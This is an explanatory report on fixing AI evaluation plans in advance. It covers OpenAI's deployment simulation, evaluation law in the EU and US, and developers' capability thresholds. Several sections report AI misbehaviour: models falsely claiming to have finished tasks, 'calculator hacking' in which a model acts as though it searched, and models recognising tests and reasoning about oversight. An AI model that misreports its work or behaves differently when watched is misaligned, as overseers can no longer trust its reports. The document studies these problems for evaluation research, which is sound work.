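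Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. Public chatbots did not exist then, so the correct answer was always no, and a result counted as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. In the other, models read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and said on which day the person ate fewer calories. Nothing had happened to make people eat less on the second day, so a result counted as manipulated if a model picked that day at least 53% of the time.

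Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. The configurations differed in wording, randomness settings and whether the model judged one item or ten at a time. In the peer-review task, 23 combinations of model and configuration produced a manipulated result. In 17 of those 23 cases (73.9%), the same configuration failed to produce one on the next model. In the diary task, this happened in 32 of 44 cases (72.7%).

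These percentages depend on how often any configuration reached the threshold. In the diary task, about a quarter of all valid results did, so a configuration chosen at random would have failed on the next model about three quarters of the time. A configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again. In the peer-review task, only about one result in eight reached the threshold, but about one in four manipulated results carried over, which is more than random choice would give. Four of the six that carried over came from prompts that asked for ten labels at once.

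Thomas and colleagues also registered a test of their own protocol on 25 March 2026, six days before the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had produced manipulated results on GPT-5.4, the latest model before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Thomas and colleagues disclose that GPT-5.4 was not on their registered list of earlier models. This deviation did not help them, because all five configurations that had produced manipulated results on GPT-5.3 would also have failed. The test was small, with seven configurations and one new model.

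The protection comes from committing to a configuration in advance, not from newer models being harder to manipulate. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a manipulated result under at least one configuration, so a researcher who could search among configurations after the release would probably have found one. The protocol also worked reasonably well against a researcher who planned around it. In simulations where the researcher registered the configuration that had worked best or most often so far, at least 60% of the manipulations failed on the next model. When resampling the diaries created a real difference between the days, the next model detected it about as often as the original model did on a repeat test.

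The protocol suits research findings because they are not about the model. If some peer reviews are AI-written, any competent model should be able to detect it, so a researcher can replace one model with another. A fitness claim, however, is about one particular model. If the hospital tests the current version's successor, it still won't know whether the current version is fit, whether the successor passes or fails. The hospital therefore has to keep the model fixed and wait for new letters.

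### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer about to release a model has a different difficulty, because the conversations that users will have with it don't exist yet. OpenAI's researchers try to predict them from the conversations users had with the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they call deployment simulation:

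1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing details that identify the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and add any that matter to the list.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader for each kind, and use the graders to estimate how often the misbehaviour will occur.
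5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

They applied the method to GPT-5.4 and, retrospectively, to three earlier releases, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others concerned deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

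OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) reports that forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a test made of difficult prompts, real user messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The prompts covered nine kinds of harmful content. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven.

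Two details weaken this comparison. Only four of the 13 changes came with the release of GPT-5.4, and the forecasts for the other nine were retrospective. A forum post about the work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, however, attributes the 92% success rate to the GPT-5.4 study alone. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven of ten.

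The difficult prompts were also not meant to represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, warns that error rates on them are not typical of average use.

### Forecasts against the assumption of no change

Anyone can make a forecast for free by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better than this. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of cases they later observed. If a forecast gives a rate *p*, and graders find *K* cases in *N* replies, the penalty per reply is:

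−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

On average, a forecaster gets the lowest penalty by giving the true rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower penalty than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation was more useful for behaviours that changed a lot, giving the closer estimate for eight of the 11 that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less.

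Two behaviours account for the poor average. One is presenting made-up facts as true. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 127 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 322, and GPT-5.2's rate of 268 would have been a better guess. The other is "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 in 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Without these two behaviours, the simulation would have been more accurate on average than assuming no change, but registration is meant to prevent excluding results after seeing them.

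Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. To isolate the effect of these differences, they had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' messages, so any change from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering could remove much of the error, but they have not yet shown this with forecasts for another release.

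### What OpenAI registered, and when

According to an appendix to the paper, the researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they describe as before GPT-5.4's release. But they also say that they measured the model's behaviour from 12 to 26 March, 7 to 21 days after its release. That puts the release on 5 March, the date the system card also gives. The one-day discrepancy matters little, because all the conversations they later measured took place after 6 March.

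The update to the forecasts matters more. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The real conversations were almost a month old by then, but the team says nobody looked at the results until 21 April. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured their own method. One had made the difficult prompts seem worse at forecasting than they were, and the other had done the same to the assumption of no change.

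| Forecasts | Against no change (20 behaviours) | Against difficult prompts (9 behaviours) |
|---|---|---|
| First registration, 6 March | better on 11 (p = 0.64) | better on 7 (p = 0.13) |
| Second registration, 20 April | better on 12 (p = 0.20) | better on 8 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | better on 11 (p = 0.66) | better on 6 (p = 0.047) |

Only the first row comes from forecasts made before the outcomes existed, and it supports neither hypothesis. For the second row, readers have to trust the team's statement that it had not seen data its own company held. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the final result against difficult prompts is not confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. They deserve credit for publishing all three rows, because a reader who saw only the second would have thought the method much better established.

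OpenAI published simulated forecasts in the model's system card, before the team improved the simulation. The next table compares these forecasts with the rates Williams and colleagues later measured, for the four kinds of harmful content that changed most among the nine that the difficult prompts covered. Each cell gives the rate per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | System card | Measured later |
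|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Hate | 27.1 → 20.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 5.0 | 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.8 → 22.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |

The card's forecasts were in the right direction only for extremism, while the revised simulation's were right for all four behaviours. Luck may explain part of this, because the behaviours are so rare and the two columns come from different samples. But the comparison suggests that the update made a large difference, so the paper's success rate does not describe the forecasts that OpenAI had when it released the model. Both versions also missed a large rise in replies that encourage emotional dependence, from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. The difficult prompts did not cover these replies.

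OpenAI concluded in the card that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in such behaviour, but didn't say how large an increase would count. As a result, nobody can say whether the prediction failed, even though the measured rate of hateful content then more than doubled and calculator hacking tripled. A forecast also needs a pass mark to serve as evidence of fitness.

Another weakness is that OpenAI used its own model, GPT-5, for all the grading, both before and after the release. If GPT-5 missed half of all harassment each time, the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly while both were half the true rate. The comparison therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict its own graders' results. Williams and colleagues say OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, but a buyer would have more reason for confidence if someone outside the company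 graded a random sample of the same replies.

Outsiders can't get the private conversations, but they can try the method on public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. In the main paper's version of this experiment, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks than for the rest, probably because old chats contain few such tasks. They also used the public conversations to compare models from four companies, and warn that their judge, itself an OpenAI model, may have been biased when it assessed OpenAI's models. Another OpenAI model ranked the companies' models in almost the same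 order, but it could share the bias.

### Whether the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Sealing the test does not solve this problem, but deployment simulation addresses it. To measure recognition, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work in a fresh session and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also used automated monitors to search its written reasoning for remarks that it was being tested for good behaviour, and for any discussion of how people oversee or grade it.

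| Source of the task | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions being tested | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The model seems to recognize most tests by obvious features of their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called `solution.py`. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with homework.

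The classification figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it considered that it was being tested while it worked. On SWE-bench, it never mentioned being tested for good behaviour, although it could identify every task as a test afterwards. The other two measures come closer to showing whether it suspected a test while working, but they would miss a suspicion that it didn't write down.

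The lower rate of remarks about testing in the simulation is a sign that the simulation was not fully realistic. One reply under the forum post suggests that models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. This happens in real use too, and the reply attributes the difference to how the simulation handled tools.

Tool use is difficult to test because a new model can't safely edit real files or send real messages. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees to test a substitute in which a second language model generates each tool's response. A third model, the judge, compared real and simulated sessions and tried to identify the real one. When the second model had no extra information, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. When it had access to the original session, a copy of the code and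 past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. The judge was GPT-5.4, and a better judge might still find differences.

The hospital can use the same approach on a small scale by having the model draft letters for real referrals, in the usual software, on the day doctors request them. Because the requests are real, they look like normal work.

### A registered trial with real users

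A simulation can estimate how often a model misbehaves, but not whether using it helps people. Testing that requires giving the model to some people and not others, then comparing them. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues registered such a trial of Therabot, a language model trained to provide talking therapy, and reported it in 2025 in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale for Therabot users and 2.6 points for those on the waiting list.

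The main outcome was the change in symptoms, which is what people want from therapy. A benchmark of how well a chatbot answers questions about therapy could not have measured it. The waiting group also improved, so without that comparison Therabot would have got credit for recovery that would have happened anyway.

The result supports the claim that Therabot works better than waiting for treatment, but not that it works as well as a human therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when they saw a problem, so the trial doesn't show how well Therabot would work if a company sold it without that supervision.

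### Cost, delay and model updates

For a narrow job, prospective tests need not be as expensive or slow as developers say. If the hospital's clinics make 20 eligible referrals a day, it will have 280 drafts in 14 working days. At ten minutes each, a doctor could grade them in about 47 hours, which is much less work than correcting thousands of bad letters later. Some outcomes take much longer to appear. The hospital might have to wait six months to learn whether better letters lead to earlier treatment.

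By then, the supplier may have replaced the model. The models that Thomas and colleagues tested include six successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, released between August 2025 and April 2026. A registered result covers only the registered version, so an update can make a careful trial out of date before publication. The hospital should therefore ask the supplier to keep the tested version available for a stated period and to give notice before changing it.

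When a new version arrives, the hospital can use OpenAI's method and have that version draft letters for the same 280 referrals. Suppose the old version passed with 252 acceptable letters, and the new one fails 20 of those but succeeds on six that the old one failed. It would have 238 acceptable letters, short of the required 249, and the hospital would know within days not to switch. If the new version does well, the hospital should still confirm the result on new referrals, because staff and supplier have already seen the old ones. OpenAI's 21-fold error is another good reason not to rely on the replay alone.

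The hospital must also decide in advance which changes require a new test, such as a new model version or a reworded prompt, and which do not, such as a new colour for the "print" button. Without such a rule, people will be tempted to call every update minor.

### Failures that nobody registered

A registration lists the failures its authors thought of, but a new model can fail in ways that no earlier model did. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report that their search of simulated replies would have found it before release. But they already knew about it when they ran the search, and it was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the search would find a rare, unfamiliar failure.

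For GPT-5.4, researchers registered the hypothesis that no new kind of deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. They found none in about 700,000 conversations, where a behaviour at that rate would produce about 20 cases. But the conclusion relies on the search finding every kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times, which is a strong assumption about problems nobody has seen before.

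Some failures are too rare to appear in a test sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of such failures by measuring the probability, *p*, that each request will produce the harmful answer. This probability can be above zero even for a request that the model nearly always refuses. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and find that the highest score in a set of requests rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

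Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces the harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 requests produces it once in 1,000. The line then predicts that the riskiest of 100,000 requests will produce it about 8% of the time. An ordinary test of 1,000 requests would probably have shown no failures.

Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 requests for instructions to make dangerous substances to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. This is accurate enough to warn a developer but not to certify a precise rate. The method assumes that users' requests will resemble those in the test, and it requires someone to specify the harmful answer before measuring its probability.

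The hospital needs people to read drafts without a checklist to catch failures that nobody can name in advance. It can register this review too, by stating that two doctors will read 50 randomly chosen letters for anything that could hurt a patient, and that a single serious problem will stop the launch whatever the score. If they find a new kind of minor problem, such as letters addressed to the wrong department, the hospital can add it to the criteria for the next test.

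## What laws and evaluation standards require to be fixed in advance

Hospitals that register an AI system's use, metric and pass mark before testing it usually do so by choice. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to set the metric and pass mark before they test, but it sets no deadline for choosing the system's use. US medical device law controls later changes to a device's use more tightly than the initial choice of use. Voluntary guides go further in some respects.

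### The EU AI Act

The Act calls an intended use the "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. A supplier therefore can't use the manual to limit its letter-writing model to patients with one illness while its brochure shows the model handling patients with five.

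According to the European Union's *Recital 74*, high-risk systems should reach a level of accuracy appropriate to their intended purpose. Under Article 9(8), providers may test a system at any time during development and must test it before they put it on the market. They must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

For the hospital's letters, the metric could be the share of acceptable drafts, and the threshold could be 85%, with a tolerated error of 5%. The Act gives no figures. If a provider set its threshold at 60% before testing, an authority could object only that 60% was inappropriate for the job.

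The Act also does not require providers to file the threshold with anyone before an ordinary test. The technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports, which would help an inspector work out the order of events. But many providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so an outsider may never check the dates.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to the following dates:

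| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market on the relevant date stays exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people well enough that parts of Articles 9 to 15 can be limited. The testing rule for some medical devices may therefore change again.

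Software that only drafts referral letters may not count as high-risk at all, whereas software that ranks emergency patients by urgency does.

### Narrowing the purpose after a bad result

Suppose Article 9(8) did apply to the letters, and the supplier had set a threshold of 85% for all adult patients. After the model scores 80 out of 100, the supplier rewrites the instructions to cover only patients with one illness, for whom 54 of 60 letters (90%) were acceptable.

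The supplier seems to comply if it then sets a metric and threshold for the narrower purpose and tests the model on new letters. The Act allows testing throughout development, which would be pointless if providers could not act on the results. Article 9(8) does not require the purpose to stay the same after the first test begins.

It is less clear whether the supplier could skip the new test and submit its existing result of 54 letters out of 60. The better reading is that it needs new letters, although no court has decided this. The Act describes testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance, and the letters that gave the supplier the idea for the restriction are not independent of it. The supplier could argue that it set the 85% threshold beforehand, but it set that threshold for a different purpose.

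The old letters would fail if the threshold allowed only a 5% chance of error, because a model with a true success rate of 85% would get at least 54 out of 60 right about 18% of the time, even without any search for a good subgroup.

A provider could also lower the threshold to 80% without changing the purpose. It could not apply the new threshold to the old results, because it had not defined that threshold before the test. It could run a new test with the 80% threshold, provided that 80% was appropriate for the purpose. The Act therefore does more to stop a provider from changing the threshold after a test than from choosing a lower one for the next test.

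Fresh tests do not fully solve the problem of repeated narrowing, because Article 9(8) does not limit the number of attempts. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unfit model, a supplier that tries ten restricted purposes in turn could have a 40% chance of passing at least once, even if the model is unfit for all ten. An inspector who reads all the signed test reports could count the attempts, but a customer who sees only the instructions could not.

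The Act limits what a provider can gain by narrowing a model's intended purpose, because providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If doctors will obviously use the model for patients with several illnesses, excluding those patients in the manual does not remove that risk, and the provider may need to enforce the limit in the record system.

Narrowing a system's intended use can sometimes take it out of the high-risk category. Hannes Snellman's *High-risk AI systems*, a law firm's copy of the relevant chapter, includes an exception for systems in the Annex III areas that pose no significant risk. A system can qualify by performing only a narrow procedural task. For example, a company whose software failed its test at choosing job applicants might instead offer it for sorting applications by file type. The duty to test against a threshold defined beforehand would then no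 longer apply. This is reasonable if customers use the software only to sort files, but it leaves a serious gap if they still use the order of the files to choose applicants.

### Approved plans for tests in the real world

The Act comes closer to preregistration when a provider wants to test an unfinished high-risk system on real cases. Under Article 60, the provider must write a plan that describes the test's objectives, method, population and duration, and submit it to the authorities before testing. The provider must also register the test, but the public usually cannot see the registration, so a hospital might have to ask the supplier for it.

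The 2026 amendments widened this arrangement. Article 60 now covers AI in products such as medical devices as well as the Annex III uses. A new Article 60a lets member states permit similar tests for another group of products, including aircraft and machinery. Under Article 60a, the provider and the national authority must agree on a testing plan. The authority could insist on a pass mark, but the amendment does not list one among the plan's required contents.

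Providers can choose this option if they want to test in real conditions before release, and they can still test on stored records without asking anyone.

### Intended use in US device law

In the United States, the FDA determines a device's intended use from the objective intent of those responsible for its labelling. It can infer that intent from labels, advertisements and other statements. As in the EU, a use promoted in advertising can therefore count as an intended use even if the label leaves it out.

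Many devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company needs a new submission for a major change to the intended use, or for any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker of IDx-DR, the program that screens eyes for damage from diabetes, could not start selling it as a glaucoma test just because the company noticed that it was good at finding that disease.

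The law places fewer limits on how a company chooses the first use it proposes for a device. A company that sees poor results in children can ask the FDA to consider its device for adults only. The agency then judges the evidence for adults, and can ask how the company chose the group and whether it chose the analysis beforehand. In a new clinical trial, the protocol normally specifies the group and the analysis before the first patient enrols. When a device is tested on stored images, it is harder for reviewers to establish that nobody saw the data before making those choices.

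Software for a hospital's administrative work generally does not count as a medical device. The supplier of a letter-writing tool might therefore have no obligations to the FDA, even though a bad letter can delay treatment. The hospital would have to get the same protections by contract.

### Fixing the tests for future versions

This system is hard to apply to AI devices because a company may want to update them every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make changes that the plan covers without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

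The FDA's guidance for AI software divides such a plan into three parts. The company first describes the changes it expects to make. It then sets out how it will develop, test and release them, including the pass marks for the tests. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests address the risks.

A company might expect to retrain its eye-screening program to read photographs from a new camera. In the plan, the company would state where the new photographs will come from, how it will keep test photographs away from the developers, and what sensitivity and specificity the new version must reach. If the new version falls short, the company can't release it under the plan. It also can't use the plan to turn the program into a general eye examination, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

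This is the strongest example in these laws of fixing a later test in advance. The company commits to the test before the new version exists, and a regulator with no stake in the result reviews the commitment. It also avoids needlessly repeating the whole approval process for every small improvement. The weakness is again the number of attempts, so a good plan should limit them or provide for new photographs.

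Similarly, under the AI Act, a change to a system's intended purpose after release can require a new assessment. But for systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

The hospital could copy the idea without a regulator. Its contract could list the updates the supplier may install, the test for each update, and the score an update must reach to replace the old version.

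### NIST's drafts

The main US guidance on benchmarks is a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which NIST introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The agency released the draft on 30 January and accepted comments until 31 March. The International Network's guide still cited the draft in July, with no sign of a final version. The guidance is voluntary and is meant mainly for technical staff who evaluate models, whether they work for developers, buyers or outside evaluators.

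The three parts of NIST's draft best practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should also document what each benchmark measures, and whether it measures the quality of interest directly or through a proxy.

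For the hospital, this would mean writing down that it wants to know whether the model can draft referral letters, and that it will use the answer to decide whether to deploy the model. That record would already expose a later switch to insurance forms. But it could still leave open whether 80% was good enough, so the hospital also needs to record the pass mark and the tolerated error.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to take reliability more seriously. It points out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before entering service, with different targets for failures of different severity, and suggests that reliability thresholds could similarly inform decisions to deploy AI.

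They also distinguish a system that helps a person from one that acts alone. An accuracy of 90% may be enough for a system that helps a person but too low for one that acts alone, which is a good reason to decide how the system will be used before setting the pass mark. If doctors read every draft letter, the hospital might accept 85%, but it should set a much higher mark if the software sends letters without a doctor's approval. A provider that removes the doctor but keeps the old pass mark is now claiming that 85% is enough for software acting alone.

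The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They found that accuracy had risen steadily while overall reliability had improved only slightly. They note that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, since one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different tasks each time. If the hospital's model always fails on letters about patients with several illnesses, the hospital can stop using it for those patients. If the failures vary unpredictably, restricting which patients it is used for will not help. A single run cannot distinguish the two cases, so the test plan should also fix the number of runs.

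In August 2026, NIST proposed a draft four-stage method for building custom tests from an organisation's own objectives (ANSI, 2026). Custom tests leave many choices to the evaluator, so it becomes more important to know when the organisation wrote down its objectives. In November, NIST opened comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which "SI" stands for "super intelligence" and "uplift" means the extra help that a model gives a person.

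### The International Network's guide

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more specific about separating development from the final test. It tells evaluators to define precisely in advance the quality they want to measure and what it excludes. They may then improve the prompt and other settings, but their log of changes should include the settings they discarded. This would show an auditor the minimum number of options they tried.

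The guide allows evaluators to refine the scoring criteria after seeing early outputs. This accommodates the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed. To keep it from contaminating the result, the guide recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which evaluators read by hand.
2. A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, on which they adjust prompts and settings.
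3. An evaluation set, typically the remaining 20% to 30%, which they use only for the final score.

The Network considers tuning on the items that produce the reported score to be one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

The percentages can mislead a hospital with few letters. If it has 100 and keeps 25 for the final test, all 25 must be acceptable to establish an 85% success rate with a 5% risk of error. A model with a true rate of 90% would manage this only about 7% of the time. The guide describes its percentages as only a rule of thumb and notes that a very large collection needs a smaller share for tuning. For a fitness claim, it makes more sense to work out the size of the final test first. The hospital might need 280 letters for the final test and could tune its prompt on 100 others.

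The guide's glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes a demanding version in which evaluators document, review and approve the experiments and draft reports of results before they gain access to the model. Writing the report first forces them to decide what they would say about a bad score. However, the guide excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, so it gives no advice on which score is sufficient. It also concentrates on tests of what models can do and leaves out studies of how they tend to behave and how much they help people.

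### What reporting standards ask for

Other standards concern what evaluators tell their readers. They differ in when the evaluator has to start writing.

STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to explain what results would have overturned their conclusion and whether they decided this beforehand. Suppose a developer concludes that a model is safe because it scored 40% on questions about laboratory work. If the developer would have concluded the same from 70%, its conclusion did not depend on the score. A reader can detect this only if the developer states what score would have changed its conclusion. But STREAM is a standard for reports, so a developer that set no such score in advance can still report honestly by saying so.

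Evaluation Cards give readers a structured description of an evaluation. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues group them with other tools for documenting or auditing evaluations. A card can make missing information easier to notice, but one filled in after the test can't prove when the evaluator chose the metric without referring to an earlier, dated record. Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators can use a similar tool, Eval Factsheets, to make questionable practices look respectable afterwards.

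*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro and colleagues, presents a protocol that divides an evaluation into six phases. Evaluators set goals and success criteria in the first phase, choose methods and specify the analysis in the second, and lodge the plan in a time-stamped repository at the end of the third. They then collect the data, analyse it and write a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

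Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered". Evaluators may adjust the protocol after a pilot and the analysis after a first look at the full data. They may also return to an earlier phase and revise the goals. This flexibility suits exploratory work because the record still shows which ideas came from the data. But if the hospital revises its goal after the first look, it needs another cycle with new letters to support the new goal.

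PREP-Eval is also less explicit than STREAM about refutation. Its success criteria concern the evaluation, such as how precisely it must estimate a score, so an evaluation can succeed even if it shows that a model is unfit. None of the six phases has a separate step for stating which result would refute the final conclusion. An evaluator can easily add one, which for a fitness claim would mainly mean stating the pass mark.

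| | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | PREP-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | report tests in a developer's model report | document an evaluation | plan, register and report an evaluation |
| Preregistration | disclose whether the developer set the conditions beforehand | needs a separate dated record | required before data collection |
| What would have refuted the conclusion | state it in the report | needs a separate statement | no separate step |

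A buyer could combine these standards in a contract for an evaluation, which is a use Carro and colleagues suggest for PREP-Eval. The hospital could require a registered plan, with an added sentence on what score would end the project, and ask for STREAM's explanation in the final report. Carro and colleagues note that large developers say very little in their latest reports about why they chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others. A contract is one of the few ways a customer can get this information.

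### When a developer's test reaches its limit

Large AI developers also set capability thresholds for themselves and promise stricter safeguards for models above them. These thresholds reverse the commercial incentive, because a developer may prefer a result that shows its model is still below the threshold.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how the evidence used to judge a threshold can change when results come close to it. One of the company's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had relied on automated tests to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they could no longer rule it out. Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even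 with better tools around it.

Anthropic's reason was that the tests had become too easy. A researcher's job includes long and loosely defined projects, so a model can pass every short test and still be unable to do the job. Critics, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, objected to replacing measurable limits with the impressions of a few employees.

Anthropic had used the old tests to show that models had not crossed the threshold, and the tests could no longer show this for this model. The company was right that they could not show that it had crossed the threshold either. The survey is a poor replacement. Even if the 16 employees had been a random sample of the staff, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed with them, at 95% confidence. The larger problem is that all 16 worked for the company whose release depended on the answer, and that they gave opinions about the model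 instead of measuring what it could do.

The company responded to the uncertainty by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, part of what its policy required above the threshold. In May 2025 it had gone further with Claude Opus 4, applying stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons. A developer could make that precaution a rule before testing by stating that if a model exceeds the range of the tests, the developer will treat the threshold as crossed until a better test shows otherwise.
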